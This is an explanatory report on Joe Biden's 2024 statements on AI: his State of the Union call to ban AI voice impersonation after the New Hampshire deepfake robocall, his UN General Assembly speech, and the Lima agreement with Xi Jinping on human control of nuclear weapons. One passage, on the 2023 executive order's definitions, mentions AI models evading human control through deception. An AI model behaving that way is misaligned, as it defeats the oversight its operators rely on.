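# Joe Biden's 2024 statements on AI: the State of the Union, the UN General Assembly and the Lima meeting with Xi Jinping

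## Biden's AI policy before 2024 and what a president's words can do

Joe Biden, President of the United States from January 2021 to January 2025, made three prominent statements about artificial intelligence in his last full year in office. On March 7, 2024, in the State of the Union address, he asked Congress to ban AI voice impersonation. On September 24, he asked the United Nations General Assembly how the world's countries should govern AI together and whether they would make it serve human life and dignity. On November 16, in Lima, he and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

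Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had legal force until his successor cancelled it within hours of taking office. None of the 2024 statements in this report changed a law on the day he made it.

### Company promises, an executive order and an agreement to talk

Biden's administration published a statement of principles, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, in October 2022. On July 21, 2023, seven of the companies building the most capable AI systems (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments at the White House. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an archive copy of the official fact sheet, lists eight commitments. The companies would test their systems before release, partly through independent experts. They would protect their model weights, the learned numbers that make up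 a trained model, and let outsiders report flaws. They would also develop ways, such as watermarks, to show people when AI had made what they were seeing or hearing. They also promised to share information about risks, publish what each system can and can't do, research bias and privacy, and use AI on problems like cancer.

The fact sheet includes no penalty for a company that falls short and makes nobody responsible for checking. Biden's spoken account was a little stronger than the written one. In *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he described companies assessing the risks of their systems and making the results public, while the written promise was to publish reports on capabilities, limitations and suitable uses, with some coverage of risks. He said in the same remarks that managing the risk would also take "some new laws, regulations, and oversight."

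Just over three months later, on October 30, 2023, he signed Executive Order 14110. An executive order is a president's instruction to the federal government, and it can rely only on powers that the Constitution or Congress has already given the president. To reach private companies, Biden used the Defense Production Act, which he associated with wartime mobilization and the development of COVID vaccines.

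In the White House transcript of the signing ceremony, Biden promised that the order would make companies "prove that their most powerful systems are safe" before anyone used them. His next lines described a narrower reporting requirement, under which companies had to tell the government about the large systems they were developing and share the results of safety tests. Under such a rule, a worrying report gives officials useful information but no power to block the product.

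The order fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, the government's official journal. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) depends heavily on its definitions, and its key term is "dual-use foundation model". Such a model is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and works across many kinds of task. It must also perform very well, or be easy to modify so that it does, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. These tasks include helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model still met the definition if its company added safeguards for users, which makes sense because people find ways around safeguards.

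The order gave most of the other work to federal agencies. The Department of Energy was to look into chemical, biological and nuclear risks, the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security were to develop cyber defenses, and the Department of Commerce was to help write standards for watermarking and labeling AI-generated content. Biden also asked for guidance to landlords and federal contractors on biased AI tools, and for a report on AI's effects on jobs. In a notice to Congress, published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75*, he said the order also introduced record-keeping and reporting rules about foreigners who rent American cloud computing.

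Donald Trump rescinded all of this on January 20, 2025, the day he took office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order had lasted less than fifteen months. Trump needed no vote in Congress to end it, just as Biden had needed none to sign it. (Work that agencies had already finished didn't vanish, but the instruction behind it did.)

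Trump signed his own order on advanced AI in June 2026, and the Congressional Research Service finds some of its tasks similar to those in Biden's. The main difference is that Biden's order made reporting mandatory. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers may choose to give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before they pass it to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service sees a weakness in this voluntary approach because major developers can decline.

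Biden's order also committed his administration to promoting AI safety with other countries, "including our competitors." The most important competitor was China, and Biden met Xi on November 15, 2023, sixteen days after signing the order, at an estate in Woodside, California. Most of what outsiders know about the meeting comes from readouts, which are written summaries that one government produces and the other has not signed.

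In the American summary, the American Presidency Project's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the leaders affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI and improve its safety through government talks. The Chinese summary, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), also records an agreement on government talks about AI, but doesn't mention AI's risks or safety. It lists AI as a field for cooperation alongside others such as climate change and counternarcotics.

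The two governments had agreed to talk, but perhaps not on exactly what to discuss. Chalfant (2023), in *Biden, Xi meeting yields new cooperation*, reported the American version, in which experts would discuss safety and risks. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the result a "modest deliverable on AI" and noted that the form and substance of the talks remained unclear. Delegations met in Geneva in May 2024.

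### What each kind of statement can do

A State of the Union address is a president's report to Congress, usually given once a year, and Congress doesn't have to act on the requests in it. A ban on voice impersonation (using AI to produce speech that sounds like a particular real person, also called voice cloning) could become federal law only if the House of Representatives and the Senate passed the same bill. The president would then sign it, or Congress would have to override a veto. A president can pressure and bargain with members of Congress but has no vote in either chamber.

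Biden's campaign for online privacy gives some idea of how likely Congress was to act on his requests. He used a State of the Union address to ask for strict limits on collecting personal data and a ban on targeted advertising to children, then repeated the request in July 2023 and again when he signed the executive order that October. In March 2024 he was still asking for a bill to protect children's privacy online, moments before he asked for a ban on AI voice impersonation. Both requests were part of what he called his "unity agenda", a list of things he thought both parties could support.

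Speeches like this have a prepared text, which the White House releases beforehand, and a delivered text, which is the official transcript of what the president said. The Office of the Federal Register (2024) published the delivered text of the 2024 address with the White House's corrections in brackets. Biden told Congress that America was in a stronger position to win the "conflict" of the 21st century against China, and the White House corrected this to "competition".

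A speech to the General Assembly has even less legal force. The Assembly seats all 193 members of the United Nations, and a president's speech there binds none of them, including the United States. Even the resolutions that member states adopt there are only recommendations on subjects such as AI. The central AI passage in Biden's *Remarks to the United Nations General Assembly in New York City* (2024) is phrased as questions rather than requests, so a government could ignore it without refusing anything.

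Biden and Xi made a political commitment in Lima, which is a public undertaking by leaders that is not a treaty and has no legal force. They signed no joint text. The White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) records Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, telling reporters that the two men had agreed on the point and that "it will be reflected in the readout". Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* (2024) presents the two countries' readouts one after the other, and the sentence on nuclear weapons is nearly the same in each. That is better evidence of a shared position than Woodside produced on AI risk, where only one side used the stronger wording.

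The commitment is still limited compared with an arms control treaty. Neither government gained the right to inspect the other's systems, so neither could verify that the other was complying. The commitment also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. That decision depends on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), a much larger system that detects attacks, informs leaders and carries launch orders. The term "human control" is also imprecise. It requires a person rather than a machine to make the decision, but people disagree about how much that person must understand and be able to change.

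The commitment also did not automatically bind the next president, who took office 65 days later. Trump could end the executive order with a signature because it was a legal instrument, but the Lima commitment gave him nothing to rescind. He could repeat it, disown it or never mention it. If he never mentioned it, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether he quietly agreed with it.

Biden's three 2024 statements may have been more than talk, because public words can serve as a first draft of a rule. In October 2023 he described his executive order on AI as building on the voluntary commitments companies had made in July. Watermarking, for example, began as a company promise, and the order then made the Department of Commerce responsible for standards for it. But Biden could sign that order himself. In 2024 he was asking other people to act: legislators, foreign governments and, in Lima,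 a rival head of state and the next US president.

### Biden's words on AI, from October 2023 to January 2025

Biden's three statements in 2024 drew on ideas he already held. At the signing ceremony in October 2023, he summed up his general view of AI: "It must be governed." He also spoke at some length about voice cloning, explaining that fraudsters could use a three-second recording of someone's voice to produce an imitation good enough to fool that person. He had watched a fake of himself and wondered, "When the hell did I say that?" The line got a laugh, and Shivaram (2024) replayed it on the radio in *Biden's legacy on AI policy* more than a year later, as his presidency was ending.

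His remedy at that point was labeling. He said that with standards for marking AI-generated content, people who heard a relative's voice on the phone would "know it's really you." This was optimistic, because a label works when the person making the recording is willing to attach one, and someone running a telephone scam isn't. In January 2024 a robocall (an automated call that plays a recorded or synthetic message) imitated Biden's voice to voters in New Hampshire. By the State of the Union he was asking for a ban on AI voice impersonations, and Nextgov's *Biden calls for ban of AI voice impersonations* (2024) mentioned the robocall in its coverage of the speech.

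Biden used other phrases throughout the period. "Safety, security, and trust" were the headings of the company commitments in July 2023. They reappeared, slightly altered, in the title of the executive order and in his 2024 speech at the UN, where he had also raised AI in 2023. He also repeatedly predicted that the near future would bring more technological change than the last fifty years had. In July 2023 he expected this within ten years, "or even in the next few years". In October he said ten years, maybe five, and at the UN in 2024 he said two to ten.

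On January 13, 2025, a week before leaving office, Biden gave a speech at the State Department about his foreign policy record. He asked his successor to continue his work in two areas, artificial intelligence and climate, a choice that Michigan Public's *Biden puts AI and climate at the top of the list* (2025) called somewhat surprising. Two days later he gave his farewell address from the Oval Office (Office of the Federal Register, *Farewell Address to the Nation*, 2025). Most of the coverage, including Michigan Public's *After half a century in politics, Biden bids farewell* (2025), focused on his warning about an emerging oligarchy.

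At the signing ceremony, Biden had called AI "the most consequential technology of our time". In the short passage on AI in *Full Transcript of President Biden's Farewell Address* (2025), he added "perhaps of all time." He warned that without safeguards, AI could threaten people's rights, privacy and work, and the country's defense. He again used the verb "govern", as he had in October 2023, saying that in the age of AI it was "more important than ever that the people must govern." He then insisted that America, "not China", must lead the world in developing the technology.

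That was only two months after Lima, and it was consistent with what Biden had said there. In the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), a few paragraphs below the sentence on nuclear weapons, Biden tells Xi that the United States will keep acting to stop others from using its advanced technology against it.

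## The call to ban AI voice impersonation

Biden's request to Congress exists in two versions. In the prepared text, which Fortune published from the Associated Press, he asks Congress to "harness the promise of A.I. and protect us from its peril" and adds, "Ban A.I. voice impersonation and more!" In the official transcript, Biden's *Address Before a Joint Session of the Congress* (2024), the first sentence is "Harness the promise of AI to protect us from peril", and the second uses the plural "impersonations".

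In the prepared text, AI is both promising and dangerous, and Congress should deal with both. Small changes in wording turn AI into the protection in the delivered text and leave the peril unspecified. The request to ban one use of AI follows naturally from the prepared text but is rather odd after the delivered one.

Biden probably misread the line. The White House corrected other slips in the transcript, including "GTB" for GDP shortly before, but did not correct this one. It isn't a typing error, because The New York Times' *Biden's 2024 State of the Union Address* (2024) and the clip NPR broadcast the next day have the same wording.

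Some reports printed the prepared wording as if Biden had spoken it. Nextgov quoted him on protecting people "from its peril". VentureBeat (2024) presented the prepared lines as the speech as delivered and credited CBS News, but the headline of CBS News' *Read the full transcript of Biden's 2024 State of the Union address* (2024) includes "as prepared for delivery".

The lines came late in the speech, in the "unity agenda" list, after fentanyl penalties and children's privacy and before veterans' care. Biden didn't name a bill or explain what "and more" meant, and the administration didn't publicly define what Congress should ban. Robyn Patterson, a White House spokesperson, told CFO Dive, a news site for finance executives, that "Congress will determine its exact approach" and that Biden wanted it to move quickly and with support from both parties.

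Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who co-directs Stanford's Human-Centered AI Institute, was in the audience. She recalled in an NPR interview (WSHU, *Why one AI expert was pleased Biden addressed AI*, 2024) that she told Biden afterwards he had made history by mentioning AI in a State of the Union for the first time. He smiled and answered that "we have to keep it safe."

Li seems to be right, but partly on a technicality. Biden talked about the rapid pace of AI in his first address to Congress in April 2021, according to Nextgov's *Biden Again Pitches Expanded Federal Research Investments to Keep U.S. Competitive* (2021), but Ballotpedia's *Joe Biden's address to joint session of Congress (April 28, 2021)* notes that the speech was not a State of the Union. The American Presidency Project's *All of our State of the Union (SOTU) Resources* explains that the addresses recent presidents gave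 soon after their inaugurations technically don't count.

### The fake Biden call in New Hampshire

NPR's interviewer also asked Li why Biden had singled out voice impersonation. She didn't know. Jason Oxman, who runs a technology trade association, told CFO Dive it was "perhaps because it happened to him".

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters there got a call in a voice that sounded like Biden's. It used one of his favorite phrases, "What a bunch of malarkey," and told people to save their votes for November, though voting in a primary doesn't stop anyone from voting in the general election. The caller ID showed a number belonging to Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party, who was helping run a write-in campaign for Biden.

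Biden needed write-in votes because he wasn't on the ballot. The Democratic National Committee had wanted South Carolina to vote first, but New Hampshire went ahead and Biden stayed out of its primary, which became important in court.

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, was behind the call. He had been working for Dean Phillips, a congressman challenging Biden for the nomination, though Phillips's campaign denied any involvement. Kramer paid Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans magician, $150 to produce the audio with voice-cloning software. VentureBeat reported that investigators traced the calls to Life Corporation, a Texas company, and to Lingo Telecom, which had carried them. Kramer then came forward and said he had wanted to warn people about AI.

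The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sent Lingo a cease-and-desist letter in early February. On February 8 it announced a unanimous ruling that AI-generated voices count as artificial under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a 1991 law against junk calls that restricts calls using an "artificial or prerecorded voice". Except in emergencies and a few other exempt cases, callers now need the recipient's prior consent to use an AI-generated voice.

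This means the robocall that presumably prompted Biden's request was already illegal when he made it. Either he wanted a broader ban or he was asking for a rule that already existed. Joe Lawlor, a lawyer interviewed in Haynes Boone's *Lawlor on ABC7 Bay Area* (2024), thought Biden meant AI-generated voices in any medium, including online posts and songs.

The penalties in the New Hampshire case concerned caller ID, not the copying of Biden's voice. In August 2024 Lingo agreed to pay $1 million to settle with the FCC because it had vouched for the caller ID on Kramer's calls without properly checking it. In September the FCC fined Kramer $6 million for using a false caller ID.

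New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer, on eleven felony charges of voter suppression and eleven misdemeanor charges of impersonating a candidate. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him of all 22. The defense argued that the January vote was a straw poll because the national party hadn't approved it, so there was no real election in which to suppress votes. His lawyers also argued that he hadn't impersonated a candidate, because Biden wasn't on the ballot and the recording never gave his name. Kramer testified that he had meant the call as a warning about AI. Juries don't have to explain their verdicts, so it's hard to know which of these arguments persuaded the jury.

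The acquittal is a decent argument for a law aimed directly at voice cloning. Prosecutors had to prove facts about an election and a candidacy, but most people were outraged by the fake voice. Under a voice-cloning law, prosecutors could have asked whether Biden had agreed to the recording, or whether Kramer meant listeners to believe the voice was Biden's.

### What a ban would cover

Read literally, Biden's phrase would cover every AI imitation of a real person's voice, whether by a con artist or a comedian. Thubron warned in *Joe Biden says he wants to ban AI voice impersonations* that a blanket ban would have far-reaching effects.

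Suppose a scammer clones a young man's voice and phones his grandmother to ask for bail money. This is fraud under much older laws, whatever technology the scammer uses. The call also violates the FCC ruling, because the voice is artificial and she never agreed to the call. Only the grandmother's consent matters under the ruling, so the scammer would break the same rule with an artificial voice that belonged to nobody. The 1991 law is about unwanted calls, and its coverage of impersonation is largely incidental.

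It also covers only telephone calls. CFO Dive described a finance worker who reportedly paid $25 million to fraudsters after they used a deepfake (a convincing AI-made imitation) to pose as the company's chief financial officer in a video conference. A video meeting may not be the kind of "call" Congress had in mind in 1991.

The FCC ruling didn't ban AI voice impersonation outside robocalls, as Nextgov pointed out, and this is the clearest gap for a new law to fill. If Kramer had posted his recording on social media instead, the ruling wouldn't have applied, even though the audio and the lie would have been the same and the audience might have been larger.

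A literal ban would also make some harmless uses illegal. A comedian might clone Biden's voice without his consent for a parody that would fool nobody. An actor might let a studio clone her voice for the Spanish dub of her film, so that the audience hears her voice saying words she never spoke. The FCC ruling doesn't affect either use unless someone puts the audio in a phone call.

People who are losing their speech to illness can keep a synthetic copy of their own voice. Jennifer Wexton, a member of Congress from Virginia with a degenerative brain disease, used an AI clone of her voice to address the House in July 2024, four months after Biden called for a ban on AI voice impersonation in the same chamber. Her use of the technology is hard to call impersonation, since the voice was her own.

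The FCC ruling comes closer to covering a patient like this than to covering a fake Biden on social media. If she uses her synthetic voice to call a new neighbor's cell phone, she is making an artificial-voice call without the neighbor's consent. In August 2024, the FCC proposed exempting callers with speech or hearing disabilities.

The main legal objection to a broad ban is that the First Amendment protects a good deal of imitation and even lying. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court sided with a man who had falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor and struck down the law that made his lie a crime. Voice cloning has already produced a similar dispute. In July 2024, Christopher Kohls posted a mock campaign advertisement with an AI version of Kamala Harris's voice. When California passed a law against deceptive election content that September, he sued, and a federal judge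 blocked most of the law within weeks.

Supporters of regulation can reply that a law could allow imitation in general but punish people who use a cloned voice to deceive someone, much as fraud law does, or who use a voice without its owner's permission. Oxman made a similar point to CFO Dive when he recommended "targeting illegal behavior — not AI itself".

Neither approach would affect the dubbed actor or the patient, but they differ on parody and commercial use. A law against deception would allow an obvious joke, but it would also allow someone to release a song in a living singer's cloned voice, as long as it was labeled honestly. A law requiring consent would protect the singer, but few politicians would license their own mockery, so legislators would have to write in an exception for parody.

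Bills taking both approaches were before Congress when Biden spoke. Senator Amy Klobuchar's bill would have banned "materially deceptive" AI audio and video about candidates for federal office. Representative Yvette Clarke's would have created new crimes for malicious deepfakes, with exceptions for parody, satire and deepfakes that the person depicted had agreed to.

A deception law seems to fit the New Hampshire case better, because the harm came entirely from voters believing the voice was Biden's. However, lack of consent would be easier to prove, since Kramer could dispute his intent but could hardly claim that Biden had given permission.

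### Federal bills and a Tennessee law

The NO FAKES Act (Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe) is the bill that has come closest to what Biden asked for. It would give everyone a federal right to control digital replicas of their voice and appearance. Donaldson (2026), writing for the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that both people and companies would be liable for making or distributing a replica without permission.

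Online platforms would have to take down unlicensed replicas. Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) put their potential liability at up to $750,000 per work. A cautious platform might well delete a lawful parody rather than risk that liability. To address this, the 2026 version of the bill includes a process for challenging wrongful removals. It also exempts nonprofit libraries, archives and educational institutions from liability for noncommercial work, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*.

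The bill has had support from both parties. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reported that the committee approved it unanimously on June 18, 2026. Sen. Marsha Blackburn, the bill's Republican sponsor, argued that AI shouldn't "give scammers and online predators a free pass", according to her office's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026).

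Trump cancelled Biden's executive order on AI, but his White House has also asked Congress to consider something similar to Biden's request. RIAA's *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act*, a statement from the American recording industry's trade association, quotes the administration's legislative framework for AI. The framework recommends a more careful version of what Biden requested, protecting people against unauthorized replicas of their voices with exceptions for parody, satire and news reporting. ArcaMax reported that Blackburn was also negotiating with the White House over a larger package that would combine the NO FAKES Act with child-safety measures and override some state laws on AI.

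On September 30, 2026, Blackburn asked the full Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which avoids a lengthy debate and a recorded vote but allows a single senator to stop it. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, blocked it. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), citing Politico, described the move as part of a long-running quarrel between the two over AI regulation. If the bill doesn't pass both chambers before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will have to start again.

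Cruz himself had faced an objection in 2024, when Senator Cory Booker objected to his request for unanimous consent for his own bill on deepfakes, the Take It Down Act, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz's Bipartisan Effort to Protect Teenagers from Deepfake 'Revenge Porn'*. Trump signed the bill in May 2025. It makes it a federal crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images, and requires platforms to remove them when a victim asks. But it covers only visual material, so it does not apply to a fake voice recording like the one in New Hampshire.

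In June 2026, Tech Times still reported that the NO FAKES Act would create the first federal right over AI voice replicas. Congress doesn't appear to have passed a broader law on voice cloning since then, and as of December 2026 it has not enacted the ban Biden asked for.

Tennessee moved faster, and its governor, Bill Lee, signed the ELVIS Act (Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security) on March 21, 2024, two weeks after Biden's speech. The state already protected people's names and likenesses, and the new law added their voices, including simulated ones. People can sue over an unauthorized clone in an online post, which the FCC ruling doesn't cover. They can also sue a company that distributes software mainly designed to make such clones. The law exempts uses such as satire and news to the extent that the First Amendment protects them.

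Without a federal law, protection depends on each state's rules on using someone's voice. Even Kramer's small operation crossed state lines. Carpenter made the audio in Louisiana, a Texas company sent it out, and people in New Hampshire received the calls.

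## The UN speech and its two questions about governing AI

Biden discussed AI in his speech to the UN General Assembly on September 24, 2024, six months after asking Congress to ban AI voice impersonation. Unlike Congress, the Assembly cannot enact such a ban. The speech was his fourth and last to the Assembly as president. He spent most of it on wars, aid and his own record, and turned to AI near the end, just before he talked about giving up his bid for a second term.

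Biden began with a forecast he had made before, this time predicting more technological change in the next 2 to 10 years than in the last 50. He didn't say how to measure this, and because the range extends to 10 years, nobody could prove the forecast wrong before 2034. He said AI would change how people live, work and fight wars. He also said it could speed up science, and that much of it could make lives better. He gave no examples, though his ambassador had given the Assembly several in March, including earlier diagnosis of disease and better prediction of floods.

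Biden said the risks ran "from deepfakes to disinformation to novel pathogens to bioweapons." These four items are closer to two, because a deepfake is one way of spreading disinformation (the fake Biden robocall was both) and someone could turn a novel pathogen into a bioweapon. In nearly every case, the danger is a person using AI to do harm.

### The resolution and the military declaration

Biden then claimed two achievements. One was "the first-ever General Assembly resolution on AI", which the United States proposed and the Assembly adopted on March 21, 2024. "First-ever" is accurate if weapons are excluded, because the Assembly had already asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, in 2023 for a report on lethal autonomous weapons, as Palayer and Bruun (2025) note in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*.

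The March 11 draft had 55 sponsors, including the United States but not China. When the Assembly adopted it ten days later, 123 other countries, including China, had joined the United States as sponsors, according to DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024). The White House said the negotiations had taken nearly four months. The Assembly adopted the text without a vote, so no country objected strongly enough to ask for one, but not all 193 members necessarily endorsed it.

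Much of the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) is about helping poorer countries get access to AI through funding, training and better infrastructure. The Assembly also encourages governments to promote testing AI systems before release and labeling AI-generated content where technically feasible. Its firmest request is that states stop using AI systems that can't be operated in line with human rights law, though each state judges which systems those are. The resolution doesn't cover military AI.

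Biden said the resolution would "start developing" global rules of the road. That was fair if "start" is taken literally, because the text contains principles and requests but no rules backed by penalties.

The other achievement Biden cited was a declaration on "the Responsible Use of AI", which he said 60 countries in the chamber had joined. He left out the word "Military" from its full title, *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, so his audience could easily have taken it for a general pledge. He also mentioned it straight after something achieved "this year", although the United States had launched the declaration in February 2023 and released a revised version that November.

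The declaration has ten measures, none of which prohibits a particular weapon. Under the declaration, governments should review whether their military AI complies with international law, and senior officials should oversee the systems with the most serious consequences. Soldiers and commanders should be trained well enough to avoid automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily. Armed forces should test their systems throughout their working lives and be able to switch off one that behaves in unintended ways. Endorsing states also promise to publish "appropriate" information about what they have done, but each government decides what is appropriate and nobody inspects the results.

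Biden's figure of 60 was probably a little high. Wang reported 45 countries in November 2023, and Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) gives 54 the following March. Five weeks after the speech, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks still spoke of "almost 60 nations", according to DefenseScoop's *Nearly 60 militaries now endorse U.S.-launched pledge on 'responsible AI'* (2024). Palayer and Bruun count 58 at the end of December. Biden may have rounded up, or he may have been thinking of the March meeting about the declaration, which drew participants from 60 countries.

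China had not joined the declaration on military AI, and its absence matters more than the number of states that had, because the declaration is less reassuring if one of the main military powers stays out. The original text had mentioned AI in nuclear command and control. According to Palayer and Bruun, the United States dropped this because some governments feared that endorsing it would legitimize nuclear weapons. Biden returned to the subject with Xi in Lima less than two months after the UN speech.

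### Governing AI and protecting dignity

Biden called these achievements "just the tip of the iceberg". He said no one knew all the answers, and offered the Assembly two questions.

Biden asked, "How do we as an international community govern AI?" He assumed that the international community should govern AI and asked only how. A year later, American diplomats rejected that assumption, at least for the UN.

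As countries and companies raced ahead with AI, Biden called for "an equally urgent effort" on its safety, security and trustworthiness. He also said everyone should share fairly in the benefits, so that AI would narrow the gap between those who have digital technology and those who don't.

Safety and sharing can conflict. Suppose a company builds a model that is very good at helping scientists design vaccines. A country with few virologists might gain more from it than a country with thousands. But the same model might help someone engineer a dangerous virus, which was one of Biden's four risks. Giving the model away would narrow the gap between those countries, but it would also make the model available to people who want to misuse it. The company could instead let foreign laboratories use the model through a monitored online service. That is safer, but the laboratories would then depend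 on a company that can cut them off.

Biden faced a version of this problem in his own foreign policy. Earlier in the speech, he said the United States was guarding its best technology so that nobody could use it against America or its partners. A government can believe in both export controls and fair sharing, but it eventually has to decide which countries get the chips. The March resolution avoids this difficulty by calling for technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms", which lets the owner of the technology refuse.

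Other speakers that week were concerned about how AI is shared among countries. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, complained of an "oligopoly of knowledge" and of power concentrated in AI companies based mainly in rich countries, according to Just Security. Malawi's president, Lazarus Chakwera, worried that AI was giving some nations unfair advantages.

Biden's other question was whether the world would make AI support "the core principles that human life has value and all humans deserve dignity". The question was largely rhetorical, since no government would answer no. He had closed his 2023 speech to the Assembly by asking whether leaders would find the courage to protect human dignity, among other things, and had answered, "We must, and we will."

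In 2024 he was more pointed. He said AI should empower ordinary people and not give dictators "more powerful shackles" on the human spirit. This standard works well for obvious cases, such as a dictator who uses face recognition to find everyone who attended a protest. It's less help with a democracy that buys the same software to look for missing children. The police could later use it on protesters too, and an elected government might well approve. The March resolution's test, whether a particular use violates people's rights, seems better than asking whether the user is a dictator. But governments still have to apply that test to themselves, and dictators are unlikely to conclude that they have violated anyone's rights.

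The value of human life is most directly at stake in war. The resolution doesn't apply there, and the declaration mostly sets out what governments "should" do.

Biden ended the passage by saying there might be "no greater test of our leadership than how we deal with AI," but he didn't define success.

### What Biden left out

He proposed no institution, no limit on AI systems and no deadline. This may be partly because he had only four months left in office and could hardly promise what the United States would do after that. But he could have supported plans that already existed, and he didn't mention them. Two days earlier, the UN's member states had adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology in which they promised to create an independent scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue about governing it.

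He also said nothing about people losing control of AI. In September 2023, Biden had told the same Assembly that the aim was for people to govern AI, "not the other way around, having it govern us." That phrase is vague, and could mean people deferring to automated decisions as easily as a system escaping its operators, but he did not repeat even that in September 2024. The administration was clearly aware of the idea. His ambassador used almost the same line when she introduced the American resolution in March 2024, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*, and Vice President Kamala Harris welcomed its adoption with a White House statement that mentioned "catastrophic risks to all of humanity".

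Biden was also firmer about timing in his 2023 speech, when he said the United States was working on rules to make AI systems safe before companies released them to the public. In 2024 he spent longer on AI and asked for "safety, security, and trustworthiness" but did not say when companies would have to demonstrate any of them.

Guterres was blunter when he opened the debate at the 2024 session, calling the climate crisis and the rapid advance of technology, particularly AI, "two existential threats". He presented the UN as the place to organize cooperation on AI. Just Security describes Biden as echoing these concerns, though his phrase "profound risks" is considerably milder. The Greek prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, pointed out that governments hold annual conferences on climate change but had no comparable framework for AI.

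China co-sponsored the American resolution at the UN that year but stayed out of the American military declaration. It also took part in a summit on military AI in Seoul two weeks before Biden's speech, but declined to join the 63 countries that endorsed the final document. China seems to have been more comfortable with broad civilian principles at the UN than with military commitments drafted elsewhere.

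### The United States turns against UN governance

The Assembly created the promised scientific panel on August 26, 2025, according to Minkara. By then Trump was president, and American policy had changed.

The clearest evidence is a pair of votes on nearly the same subject. In 2024, the United States supported a resolution on military AI, and only Russia and North Korea voted against it. In November 2025, it voted against a similar one, as Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reported. The full Assembly adopted that resolution on December 1 by 167 votes to 5, with the United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi opposed, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. (The United States also opposed a resolution on AI in nuclear systems at the same session.)

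American diplomats wrote in the United States' *Explanation of vote* that their country would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI." They called any attempt to decide AI's future at the UN "a gross violation of national sovereignty" and argued that it would hold back innovation. They said the United States was already the "gold standard" for using AI, because its military had been the first to issue a policy on autonomy in weapons and to adopt ethical principles for AI. They were willing to discuss AI with other countries, but outside the UN.

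This was strong language for a resolution whose most concrete step was a three-day informal meeting in Geneva. The Assembly can only make recommendations, so it's hard to see how a meeting could violate American sovereignty. The objection makes more sense as a worry about where such meetings lead. The diplomats wrote of "starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" to a global regime. That worry had a basis, since Biden had presented his own resolution a year earlier as a start on global rules.

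The "gold standard" argument is weaker. Even if the American military uses AI with great care, other militaries aren't obliged to follow its example, and their systems are a large part of what Americans have to worry about.

The dispute came up again on February 12, 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members. The United States asked for a recorded vote and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay voting with it. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favor, as did China and Russia, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026).

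Lauren Lovelace, speaking for the United States, called the panel an overreach and objected to the "non-transparent way" the UN had chosen its members. She wanted countries to keep the governing of AI away from the UN, and said the United States wouldn't hand authority over it to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, since those regimes wanted "controlled surveillance societies". Biden had feared much the same thing when he talked about dictators and shackles, but he concluded that countries should govern AI together.

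Guterres said the 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three UN bodies. He argued mainly that the panel would give every country, whatever its technical capacity, independent scientific advice. Uruguay, speaking for a large bloc of developing countries and China, wanted those countries to have a fair part in shaping AI governance. Governments hand the panel very little authority. According to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, it writes an annual report that summarizes and assesses existing research. Governments can ignore that report.

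### Guterres's call for a framework within a year

On November 23, 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. They could start with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses, so they could learn from one another's mistakes. His proposal was much closer to a plan than anything in Biden's speech, because it had a deadline and gave governments something to negotiate.

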